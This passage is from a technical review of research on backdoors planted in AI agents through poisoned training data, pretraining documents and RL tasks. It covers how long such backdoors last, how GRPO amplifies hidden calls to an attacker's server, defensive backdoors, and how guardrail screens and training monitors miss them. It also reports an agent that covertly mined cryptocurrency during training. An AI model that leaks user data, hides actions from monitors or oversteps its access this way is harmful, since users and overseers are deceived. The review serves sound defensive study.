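Both studies used a similar amount of poison, so the amount probably doesn't explain why the results differ so much. The clean training was much heavier in the coding study:

| | τ-Bench agents | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples used to plant the backdoor | about 2,000 | 2,345 |
| Clean examples | 1,000 to 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Updates to the weights in clean training | about 60 to 310 | 3,000 |
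| Learning rate in clean training | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |
| Attack success afterwards | above 90% | 7% to 20% |

Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate roughly indicates how far training can move the weights. By that measure, the clean training of the coding agents was about 480 times as large as the longest full fine-tuning run on τ-Bench. Boisvert and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher to plant their retail backdoor than to try to remove it. Their τ-Bench result therefore shows that a backdoor can survive light fine-tuning, which many developers might well do, but it provides little evidence about whether one would survive a full training run.

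The type of data may also matter. The coding agents' clean traces came from the same kind of work as the poisoned ones, while most of the clean τ-Bench data came from a general collection.

There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the coding percentages. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so a measured 20% could reflect a true rate from about 13% to 29%. Zhan and colleagues had also run an earlier version of the experiment in which the attacker's and the developer's traces could share some tasks. In that version, attack success after clean training was 40% rather than 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 49% rather than 8% for the smallest one. Planting the backdoor also badly damaged the largest model, which solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard coding benchmark before the attack, 6.7% after it and 5.3% after clean training. Few developers would have kept a model that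 damaged, so how much of its backdoor remained matters less in practice.

Even a low leak rate after clean fine-tuning can matter. If a deployed agent meets the trigger in 50 separate tasks and leaks 7% of the time, the chance of at least one leak is about 97%. An attacker can also train a backdoor specifically to survive later fine-tuning. In the same study, this raised the rate that remained in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 74%.

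### Why more of the same data may not help

Zhan and colleagues kept training the 7-billion-parameter model to try to reduce the remaining 20% attack success rate. Another 3,100 updates on the same traces lowered it only to 17%, and a further 800 left it at 16%. When they switched to 4,871 traces that the model hadn't seen, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

This is consistent with the idea that a model learns little from data it already fits, and it makes it less surprising that the backdoor persisted fully in the web experiment. However, the new traces recorded failed attempts at the tasks, so the failures, rather than the novelty of the traces, may have disrupted the backdoor. Training on failed attempts might also make the agent worse at its tasks, but Zhan and colleagues did not measure this.

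Clean data seems to work best when it directly trains the behaviour that the backdoor alters. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor in chat models by poisoning examples that taught the models to refuse harmful requests. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses, using pairs from a harmlessness dataset. When the pairs were clean, the models' responses scored about the same with and without the trigger, so the backdoor had stopped working.

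An earlier study of poisoned pretraining data, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), found a similar exception. Attacks that made a chatbot produce gibberish, reveal its hidden context or favour certain claims survived later training. The attack that made it comply with harmful requests did not, although *Sleeper Agents* had led people to expect that it might. Safety training contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, so it counteracts that backdoor even when the requests don't include the trigger. Ordinary agent traces don't counteract data leaks in the same way, because they show the agent doing its tasks without leaking anything, which a backdoored agent already does when the trigger is absent.

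How the attacker planted the backdoor also affects how long it lasts. Souly and colleagues used three mixtures of clean and poisoned data to give a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. All three versions worked almost perfectly at first. Over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, their success rates declined slowly and at different speeds, and one that initially fell faster than another later became the higher of the two. Measuring attack success immediately after planting would not have predicted these differences.

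### Poison in the pretraining data

An attacker who doesn't publish a base model can still poison one by putting documents on the web that its developer later collects for pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether such a backdoor could survive the training that turns a base model into an agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all of them clean. The malicious action was to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the same backdoor could do different things later.

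The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place in the agent's input. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in ordinary requests from its employees. Some of the poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others were ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a note about a software change, that described the link between the trigger and the command as a normal fact about a computer system.

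After all the clean training, the models poisoned with stated rules produced the malicious command this often:

| Parameters | File path: any of 32 attempts | File path: single attempt | Rare string: any of 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

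The headline figure of 92.7% counts a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts at it produced the command. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²

which reaches 92.7% when p is only about 8%. The true single-attempt rate was much higher than that, at 50.9%, and this is the number to compare with most other attack success rates for agents. Hu and colleagues defend the larger figure on the grounds that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a fair point about risk, but real users rarely send the same request 32 times. The results also varied between training runs, with single-attempt rates from 37.2% to 61.8% for the three largest models and from 1.5% to 25.7% for the medium-sized ones.

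Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor much more active. The largest models with the file-path trigger produced the command in a single attempt 3.8% of the time on average after pretraining and 48.7% after supervised fine-tuning. That rate barely changed during preference training and reinforcement learning. A pretrained model continues text and hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives a request and answers with a command. Supervised fine-tuning teaches that format, and the model can then use the link between trigger and command that it learned in pretraining. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could easily miss the backdoor, although one of the three largest models produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 85% of requests before any fine-tuning.

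Poisoning with stated rules worked far better than poisoning with sample conversations. With the file-path trigger, the largest models produced the command in 50.9% of single attempts when poisoned with stated rules, but in only 0.1% when poisoned with conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a sample conversation teaches a way of responding, which later clean conversations can easily overwrite, while a stated rule is more like a fact. Clean training teaches the agent to use a terminal but doesn't contradict that fact, so the agent can still apply it in a format that didn't appear in the poisoned documents. Variety may also have played a part, since the prose documents came in 50 styles and the conversations in 20.

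This difference may help explain why clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in the coding agents of Zhan and colleagues but not this one. Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor with examples of the malicious action, not with statements about it. The amount of training can't explain the different results, because the supervised stage here ran for about 11,000 updates at a similar learning rate, with larger batches. If stated rules do last longer, experiments on poisoned traces may understate what an attacker could achieve by writing ordinary documents.

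The attack needed many poisoned documents. With 250, which was enough for Souly and colleagues to make models produce gibberish, Hu and colleagues saw no malicious commands after clean training in any of the five cases they tried. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model produced the command in 0.07% of single attempts. The higher requirement isn't surprising, because this attack, unlike the gibberish one, had to produce an exact command in a new format after three more stages of training.

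### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

If clean traces don't counteract the link between trigger and action, a developer might want to train on examples in which the trigger appears and the agent ignores it, but the developer doesn't know the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested an indirect method. The developer first plants a second backdoor with a trigger and action they choose, then trains the agent to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

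The experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, on simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The trigger was the user's location, their network address range, the language of their request, or a very formal style. The malicious actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. In every poisoned trace, the agent announced that it had recognised the trigger before taking the malicious action, so the researchers could measure recognition and action separately.

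Planting the second backdoor had four possible effects on the first:

| Outcome | What happened when the original trigger appeared | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The original action occurred less than 5% of the time, and the agent usually no longer announced the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouting | The agent still announced the trigger but had stopped taking the original action | 19 |
| Partial survival | The result fell between the other categories | 10 |
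| Persistence | The original action still occurred at least half the time | 15 |

These add up to 100, but Huang and colleagues report 115 experiments. In the other 15, the defender failed to implant the backdoor. The 56% erasure rate therefore excludes those cases, and would be 49% if it included them. Leaving them out is reasonable if the defender can try again, because defenders know their own trigger and can check whether it works.

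In a rerouted model, the original trigger can set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's. This happened at least half the time in 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, and more often when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. Some cases the researchers counted as erased also produced the defender's action. The defensive backdoors in these experiments used actions from the same harmful list as the originals, so stopping at this point could leave an agent that transfers money because of the defender's backdoor. A defender could lower that risk by choosing a harmless action.

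The second step, training the agent to ignore the known trigger, removed most of what was left. Huang and colleagues report detailed results for 40 runs. In 22 of them, the agent learned to continue the user's task as though the trigger were absent, and the original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21. In the other 18, the agent learned to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action, and the attack's success rate ended below 5% in 14. However, in many of the 40 runs, planting the defensive backdoor had already disabled the original one, so 35 out of 40 is not the success rate of the second step alone.

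This procedure could work better than plain clean data because it gives the agent examples in which a trigger is present and the right response is to behave normally. If the two backdoors rely on some of the same mechanisms inside the model, training against one also weakens the other. The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, which supports this explanation.

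Yet that evidence partly reflects how Huang and colleagues built the backdoors. Triggers of the same type shared the same announcement, which gave the two backdoors an obvious link that a real attacker need not provide. They also made both backdoors from the same kind of traces, while a real defender wouldn't know what the attacker's traces looked like. And they didn't compare their method with equally heavy training on clean data. Half of the traces used to plant the defensive backdoor were clean, and the learning rate was 30 times that in Boisvert and colleagues' τ-Bench experiments. That much training might have removed some of the original backdoors whatever the data contained.

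The procedure was less effective when the attacker had planted several backdoors in the same model. With two to four, the defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Huang and colleagues then took models in which at least one original backdoor had survived and trained them to ignore the defender's trigger. Afterwards, the original attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time in 19 of 21 cases. Training directly against one of the original triggers, which the defender would have to know, brought only 52 of 60 other backdoors below 5%. Training against the network-address trigger helped least, and in one such case a backdoor that transferred money after requests in French still worked every time.

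Durability also seemed to depend on which model had written the poisoned traces. Huang and colleagues took five of the most persistent backdoors and planted them again with traces from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five. Because the researchers had picked these five for their persistence, some might have been less durable in a second trial even with the same teacher.

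Planting a backdoor can also damage the agent. In one set of tests, two of seven backdoors reduced success on ordinary tasks to between 0% and 4% at the researchers' usual learning rate, although slightly lower and higher rates did much less harm. A defender would notice the damage and could try another rate. But they could not directly check whether the original backdoor was gone, because they don't have its trigger.

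## What reinforcement learning does to a planted backdoor

Unlike clean supervised training, reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks itself and makes the actions from its better attempts more likely. Developers often run it last, after supervised fine-tuning, so any behavior it strengthens will be present in the released model. Its effect on a backdoor depends on whether the trigger appears in the training tasks and whether the malicious action changes the reward.

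### How GRPO decides what to reinforce

Most of the evidence comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward, commonly 1 for success and 0 for failure. The advantage of attempt i in a group of G attempts is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

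where std is the standard deviation. Training makes the model's output in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and its output in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. Most versions also limit the size of each update and penalise the model for moving far from a reference model, usually the one that entered this stage.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent solves a task and also sends a customer's record to a stranger, the tokens that send the record get as much credit as the tokens that solve the task.

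Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. In one, it calls a service run by an attacker and gets the right answer. In the other seven it works alone and is right twice. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484, which gives these advantages:

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 that calls the service and is right | 1 | +1.29 |
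| 2 that work alone and are right | 1 | +1.29 |
| 5 that work alone and are wrong | 0 | −0.77 |

The attempt that called the service gets no more credit than the two that succeeded without it. But the seven attempts without it have an average advantage of (2 × 1.29 − 5 × 0.77) / 7 ≈ −0.18. On average, then, training encourages calling the service and slightly discourages working alone. The difference between the two averages is

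(success rate with the service − success rate without it) / std

or (1 − 2/7) / 0.484 ≈ 1.48 here. It is zero if the service makes no difference to success and negative if the service makes success less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If the attempt that called the service had been the only right one of the eight, its advantage would have been 2.65 instead of 1.29. A helpful service would therefore get the most credit on the tasks that the model fails most often.

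GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so it learns nothing when all eight earn the same reward. It also can't reinforce a call that the model never makes.

### When the trigger is absent from training

Boisvert and colleagues ran GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter retail agent they had trained on 5% poisoned data. They used 200 tasks that did not contain the trigger and rewarded the agent only for completing the task.

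| Passes through the 200 tasks | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The gain of about ten points in task success is roughly 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent's final score was also higher than the 41.7% that supervised training on clean traces had achieved. A developer who had worried about the poisoned agent's lower score would no longer see a problem.

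Boisvert and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to the reward, which doesn't penalize a leak as long as the agent completes the task. Such rewards do lack that penalty, but this experiment doesn't test whether that is why the backdoor survived. Without the trigger, the agent almost never leaked, so a reward that punished every leak would probably have given the same result. The backdoor survived for the same reason that it can survive clean supervised training.

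Three passes through 200 tasks is also light training. Heavier clean supervised training weakened the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues planted in coding agents, and a much longer reinforcement learning run might do the same as a side effect. The other available results agree with the retail test. For example, GRPO left the pretraining backdoor of Hu and colleagues almost unchanged.

An attacker who publishes a finished model can use reinforcement learning to repair the damage that poisoning did to its performance. Syros and colleagues did this with their coding agents, using 100 to 200 tasks. Twelve GRPO steps raised the smaller model's score on TerminalBench-Lite from 24.1% to 35.6%, above the original model's 31.0%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 38.1% to 40.9%, closer to the original model's 42.9%. The attack's success rate also rose, from 94.8% to 96.2%.

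They conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance, but the larger model's overall scores barely moved. After 22 steps of training, it scored 36.5% on TerminalBench-Lite, compared with 35.8% before the training and 40.9% originally. Its SWE-bench score stayed about seven points below the original. The recovery looks much better when runs that hit the time limit are excluded, but those runs still leave users with unfinished tasks. Attack success for this model was 84.1% before the training and 83.8% after it.

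Syros and colleagues turned off the penalty for moving away from the reference model because the reference was their own poisoned model, and the penalty would have hindered recovery. If a developer unknowingly starts from a poisoned model, keeping the penalty discourages change from that model and may help preserve the backdoor.

### When the malicious action does not affect the reward

The trigger may appear during reinforcement learning if, for example, the training environment includes the attacker's page or tool. A retail agent that leaks a record and then completes the task earns the same reward as one that only completes the task. The difference in average advantage is zero, so training does not systematically strengthen or weaken the leak. The extra call might slightly lower the agent's average reward if it sometimes runs out of steps.

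Even if leaking did lower the reward, GRPO could be slow to correct a strong backdoor. If an agent leaks 99.7% of the time, about 98% of groups of eight attempts will contain only leaks (0.997⁸ ≈ 0.976), with no leak-free attempt for comparison. The redirection attack that Boisvert and colleagues tested should be much easier to train away. It worked only 69% of the time, so about 95% of groups of eight would contain at least one attempt in which the agent stayed on the site and might finish its task.

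Training with outcome rewards can even teach an agent to link a cue to a needless action when nobody planted that link. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an agent on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which a Python interpreter is useful. In one run, they added an irrelevant tag that looked like a web-index label to every factual question. When they put the same tag on school mathematics problems that the agent hadn't seen, its rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Its accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it), so a test of final answers would have missed the needless searches almost entirely.

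Tags associated with Python had little effect on how often the agent used Python for factual questions. The agent had improved a lot at the factual questions during training but hardly at all at the mathematics, and the researchers suggest that such habits form only around tools the agent has learned to use well. The meaning of the tags also mattered, as putting Python-like tags on the factual questions instead raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

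These habits came from the reinforcement learning data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a backdoor planted before that training. It does show that a reward for the final answer can fail to remove a tool call that depends on irrelevant text, and can even teach one.

### When the malicious action earns reward

An attacker can also make the malicious action useful to the model. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, November 2026) tests such an attack on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The attacker poisons the supervised fine-tuning data with examples in which the model sends the user's question to an outside server and uses the reply in its answer. The attacker runs the server and has it return correct answers. The developer then runs GRPO on clean tasks with an honest reward.

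Before reinforcement learning, the models called the server in 0% to 0.2% of attempts, so a spot check would probably have found nothing. Afterwards, they called it in 40% to 98% of attempts on the training tasks and for 13% to 30% of held-out questions from other datasets. Each call gives the attacker the full prompt, so the attacker collects the developer's tasks during training and whatever users type after release.

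One version of the backdoor had no trigger and could act on any question. The other was triggered by a stock instruction that accompanies multiple-choice questions in public datasets. This attack needs its trigger to appear in later training, where most attackers would want it absent, because GRPO can only strengthen calls that the model makes. An attacker can find suitable phrases in public datasets without seeing the developer's data. With this trigger, Qwen's call rate on held-out questions rose from about 1% to 30%, and it never called the server when the trigger was absent. Haiku reached about 73% with the trigger but also called the server about 7% of the time without it, often enough that the operators of a busy service would notice.

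The paper's introduction gives a rate of up to 95% for the triggered version. That figure appears to come from comparing possible triggers on models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so it is a poor measure of amplification.

The cause is the difference in success shown in the worked example. In one Qwen run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% as the call rate rose from 2% to 97%. Lai and colleagues report that calls to the server began to earn a higher advantage at around step 80, and that the call rate climbed only later. They also report a call rate of exactly zero for the first 144 steps, which can't be true if some calls were already earning an advantage. The rate may have been too low to measure. The mechanism doesn't depend on this detail, since it follows from the advantage formula.

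### What the amplification requires

The attack needs a training environment that lets the model reach the internet, and a server that stays online throughout. It also assumes that the developer uses public reinforcement learning tasks, whose answers the attacker can look up, and that those tasks overlap with the supervised fine-tuning data.

The initial backdoor must also be strong enough for reinforcement learning to amplify. Lai and colleagues repeated the full 600-step run from a Qwen model with a lower poison rate of 2%, and the call rate did not rise. GRPO would have nothing to amplify if the model almost never made a call. The Qwen settings give 64 attempts per step, so the model would call the server about once every eight steps at a call rate of 0.2%, and about once every 800 steps at 0.002%.

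It is unclear how much poisoned data is enough, because the main text describes 2% as the lower rate while the appendix puts the poisoned share below 1% in all experiments. The counts are somewhat more informative. The triggered version used 30 poisoned examples for Qwen and 9 for Haiku, and the researchers estimate that the version without a trigger needs about 3,000 on Qwen to reach a similar level. They suggest it needs more because it has to overcome the model's habit of answering directly on every question, rather than on a small share of prompts.

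Several features of the experiment made calling the server unusually rewarding. The server held the correct answer to every training and test question. The researchers capped Qwen's responses at 640 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a hard problem, and the prompts offered the models no legitimate tools. An agent with a good search engine, a code interpreter and time to think would succeed more often without the server, so calling it would add less reward. If the tasks were private, the attacker would also have to generate answers instead of looking them up. The researchers' server could fall back on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than either model they attacked, but an attacker targeting a frontier model may not have a stronger model to use.

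More varied training data did not help the developer. When Lai and colleagues expanded the reinforcement learning data from five datasets to seven, the models called the server more often on unfamiliar questions.

### Biases that the server's replies leave behind

The server can add other material to its correct answers. Training reinforces the text the model writes, but doesn't make it imitate the text of a tool's reply. In another experiment, the server sent Qwen a request to copy a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer into its response. Since every token in a successful attempt gets the same advantage, GRPO reinforced the copied advertisement along with the correct answer.

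On 103 held-out questions about which printer to buy, the share of responses that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%. Mentions of the model's earlier favourite fell from 64% to 21%. The researchers also had the server attach examples of insecure code. They then tested 300 programming requests and counted only the responses in which the model had not called the server:

| Poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning | Insecure code before reinforcement learning | Insecure code after |
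|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 80 | 4% | 26% |
| 100 | 6% | 52% |
| 300 | 6% | 72% |

The model without poisoned examples never called the server and did not become less secure, so ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't explain the increase. Blocking the server after training would stop the leak of prompts but not the insecure coding, which is now in the weights. The effect was smaller in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, a larger model, where insecure code rose from 8–12% to 18–22%. Those runs used at most 50 poisoned examples, so they don't show that the model is more resistant.

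Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement and identified it as an attempt to make it promote a product. Lai and colleagues attribute the refusal to its safety training. The model still called the server, a call that looks like ordinary tool use. An open request to advertise is also easy to recognise, and a model might accept a subtler addition, such as a technical answer with a flaw in it.

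### Poisoning the reinforcement learning tasks

An attacker can plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning itself by contributing tasks. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, tested this with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. They added 200 poisoned tasks to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science or coding problems without changing the checking program.

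Each poisoned task combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request. Its instructions and worked examples lead the model, if it refuses, to stop before answering the ordinary problem. The checker scores only the answer to that problem, so a refusal gets no reward, while a response that complies and then solves the problem gets the full reward. The long instructions serve as the trigger.

GRPO needs some attempts to succeed and others to fail, so the instructions also make the model choose at random whether to comply. Guo and colleagues tried candidate tasks on other models and kept those with the most varied results. Without this selection, attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 64.5% to 47.8%.

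Across five models and three kinds of task, the average rate of harmful responses to triggered requests rose from about 14% to 69%. The paper's abstract gives an average of 73%, which doesn't match the detailed results. Part of the effect comes from the trigger text, which works as a weak jailbreak even without poisoned training. On HarmBench, the trigger raised the original Qwen-2.5-7B's rate from 23% to 31%, and poisoned training raised it further to 64.5%. The amount of clean data made little difference, as Souly and colleagues had found for supervised fine-tuning.

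Guo and colleagues compared this reinforcement learning backdoor with a supervised one, using 200 poisoned examples for each. On requests like those in training, the supervised backdoor worked more often, 78.8% of the time against 68.9%. On two benchmarks of harmful agent tasks and harmful code, it worked 38.9% of the time, while the reinforcement learning backdoor worked 81.9% of the time. CROW, a method for removing backdoors, reduced the supervised backdoor's success rate to 23.5% and the other's to 61.0%.

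So buying tasks instead of recorded traces doesn't remove the risk of poisoning. But the method has so far produced only backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and its long triggers are easier to spot than a short notice on a web page. The user who types the trigger also benefits by getting forbidden content, whereas the user in the retail attack is the victim.

### Rewarding individual steps

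Boisvert and colleagues propose future work on process reward models, which score the steps of an attempt instead of only its result. GRPO can use such scores. In the version described in *DeepSeekMath*, it normalises each step's score across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. A low score for a leak would therefore discourage the leak and the steps that led to it, but not the useful work that followed.

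The best evidence comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues. They had a small model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the attempt's reward for each unnecessary one. With the web-index tag present, needless searches on the school mathematics problems fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. The tag was present throughout training, though, so the agent had many chances to make the mistake and lose reward for it. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't make sure it appears in training, and if it never appears, there are no leaks to penalize.

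When the malicious action helps the model succeed, a small penalty may not discourage it. In the worked example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of the attempt that called the attacker's service leaves it with 0.5, while the attempts without the service average 2/7, or about 0.29. The attempt's advantage falls from 1.29 to 0.44 but stays positive, so training still reinforces the call. To prevent this, the penalty would have to exceed 0.71, the difference in success rates between attempts with and without the service.

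A judge that scores whether each call is necessary is also poorly suited to detecting this attack. Yang, Zhang and colleagues count a call as necessary if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it. On a hard question, a call to a server that has the answer might pass that test. To detect the attack, the judge would need the rules on which services the agent may contact and what it may send them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that a model can learn to produce steps that a process reward model scores highly but that aren't good. A data transfer that resembles routine compliance logging might score well for the same reason.

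### Monitoring the training run

Monitoring is more promising against amplification than against a backdoor whose trigger never appears in training, because amplification requires the model to misbehave openly and often. But the monitor has to look for the right behavior. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model for harmful content, on 409 of Haiku's training attempts. It flagged 13, none of which was a call to the attacker's server. They then used Claude Haiku as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. The best version flagged 22 attempts, one of which was a real call, for a precision of 4.5%. Precision doesn't measure how many calls the auditor missed.

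This is a poor result for general-purpose auditing, especially because the instructions listed unauthorised requests to outside servers as suspicious. Lai and colleagues still expect that a reviewer looking for unusual tool calls would probably find the attack. Counting outgoing connections by destination might be enough, because in the runs without a trigger a growing share of attempts, and eventually most, contacted the same unfamiliar server. The researchers mention a case in which network evidence did work. Firewall alerts revealed that Alibaba's ROME agent had opened a hidden network connection during reinforcement learning and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which training-time monitoring had missed.

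Lai and colleagues say that models' behaviour during reinforcement learning is largely unmonitored, but some developers already analyse training attempts for other reasons. *SearchArt* (2026), on training a search agent, reports an automated system that looks for reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) and odd patterns of tool use. The developers used its findings to penalise redundant calls. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that needs no predefined list of bad behaviours. It can compare a model's actions with those of a model that has had no reinforcement learning and pick out the distinctive ones. This should help detect amplification, where a rare action becomes common, but it would be less useful for a backdoor that was equally strong before and after training.

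A developer can also prevent this form of amplification by limiting network access during training to approved addresses. A blocked call returns no answer, so it earns no extra reward. If the agent needs the open internet during training, the developer can later retest it offline on some of the training tasks that need no outside information. A model that has learned to solve these tasks should do about as well as before, while one that has learned to get answers from the attacker's server should do much worse.

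## Screening collected traces before training

Later training does not reliably remove a backdoor, so developers have good reason to look for poisoned traces before training on them. Screening traces is in some ways easier than guarding an agent while it works, because developers can examine the complete trace and compare it with thousands of others before deciding whether to keep it. A false alarm removes one training example but doesn't interrupt anyone's task.

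### Why single steps mislead

As the poisoned retail conversation showed, sending a customer's data to an outside server can be legitimate or harmful, depending on the user's goal and what has already happened in the run.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain give two examples from AgentDrift, their collection of synthetic agent traces. In one, a bank customer asks about a loan and its fees. The fee lookup returns a made-up policy along with the fees, and the agent registers a stranger as a payee. Registering a payee is a routine banking action, so it looks wrong only to someone who knows what the customer asked for. In the other, an employee asks for a summary of an email thread. The thread mentions forwarding a document to an audit address, and the summary mentions a payment. The audit address belongs to the employee's own company, and the summary goes only to colleagues the employee named, so the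 trace is harmless even though it sounds alarming.

A screen that looks at one action at a time can estimate only

Pr(harmful | aᵢ)

but the developer needs

Pr(harmful | g, o₁, a₁, …, oᵢ, aᵢ)

where g is the user's goal and the other terms are the run so far.

### Four guardrail models on poisoned traces

Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models over their poisoned datasets. In each cell below, the first number is the detection rate (the percentage of poisoned samples that the model caught) and the second is the false-positive rate (the percentage of clean samples that it flagged):

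| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning, web | Direct poisoning, retail | Environment poisoning, web | Environment poisoning, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.19 / 0.62 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 7.46 / 9.32 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

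The only good result is on environment-poisoned web data, where AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned traces with no false positives. It was probably recognising the prompt injection rather than the malicious action. It caught only 3.19% of the directly poisoned web traces, which contain the same kind of call to an outside server but no instruction to make it.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean retail data because it flags addresses and card details, which are common in those conversations. Its detection rate on environment-poisoned retail data was 20.8%, but Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only if the model flagged the turn containing the injected text, and it often flagged a customer's message instead. Discarding every conversation with a flag would therefore remove more of the poison than that rate suggests. It would also remove about half of the clean data,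 so the poison rate might hardly change.

Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught an even smaller share of the environment-poisoned web data than of the directly poisoned data. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the injected instructions jailbreak these models, so they miss the harm. That is possible, but both models also flagged fewer of the clean web samples in the environment-poisoned dataset, which contained no injected instructions. Those clean samples came from a different collection run, so the two datasets may differ in how often these models flag them, regardless of poisoning.

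### How often a flag is right

Suppose p is the poison rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is then

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The environment-poisoned web data had 1,242 poisoned samples among about 54,000. At the rates in the table, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would flag 82 of the poisoned samples and about 3,165 of the 52,758 clean ones:

82 / (82 + 3,165) ≈ 2.5%

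Only one in 40 of these flagged samples is poisoned. Checking random samples would work almost as well, because 2.3% of all the data is poisoned. Similarly, only 4.5% of the auditor's flags in the reinforcement learning study were correct.

Such low precision matters most when people have to review the flagged samples. A developer could instead delete them all unread, and losing 6% of the clean data would often be acceptable. The bigger problem with GPT-OSS-Safeguard would then be its low detection rate, because deleting everything it flagged would leave 1,160 poisoned samples and a poison rate that still rounds to 2.3%.

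### Whether enough poison survives

Boisvert and colleagues argue that enough poison would survive even the strictest of these screens. For the web data, they calculate that AprielGuard would miss 372 samples, more than the 225 that had some effect in direct poisoning. At a detection rate of 69.3%, the number should be

1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381

though the correction doesn't affect their argument. For the retail data, they calculate that GPT-OSS-Safeguard would miss 158 of 200 poisoned conversations, when 100 were enough for a 97% attack success rate.

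The 381 poisoned traces that survived screening fall between the 225 samples that had some effect in direct poisoning and the 454 that brought near-certain success. Those two thresholds were measured with a different trigger, and environment poisoning might need fewer examples because the original models already obeyed the injected instruction some of the time. The surviving traces would probably make a student more obedient to the injected text, but no student was trained on the screened data, so the experiments don't show by how much.

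The argument also assumes that the developer deletes the flagged samples without reading them. AprielGuard would flag about 861 samples with few or no false alarms, and all of them would contain the same block of text. Anyone who read a few would notice it, and could then find the 381 poisoned samples that AprielGuard missed with a text search. An attacker could make this harder by varying the wording and the destination address, but each version would have to mislead the teacher.

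The case is stronger for direct poisoning, where the thresholds were measured with the same triggers and the guardrails did worse. For k poisoned samples to survive a screen, an attacker has to plant about

k / (1 − d)

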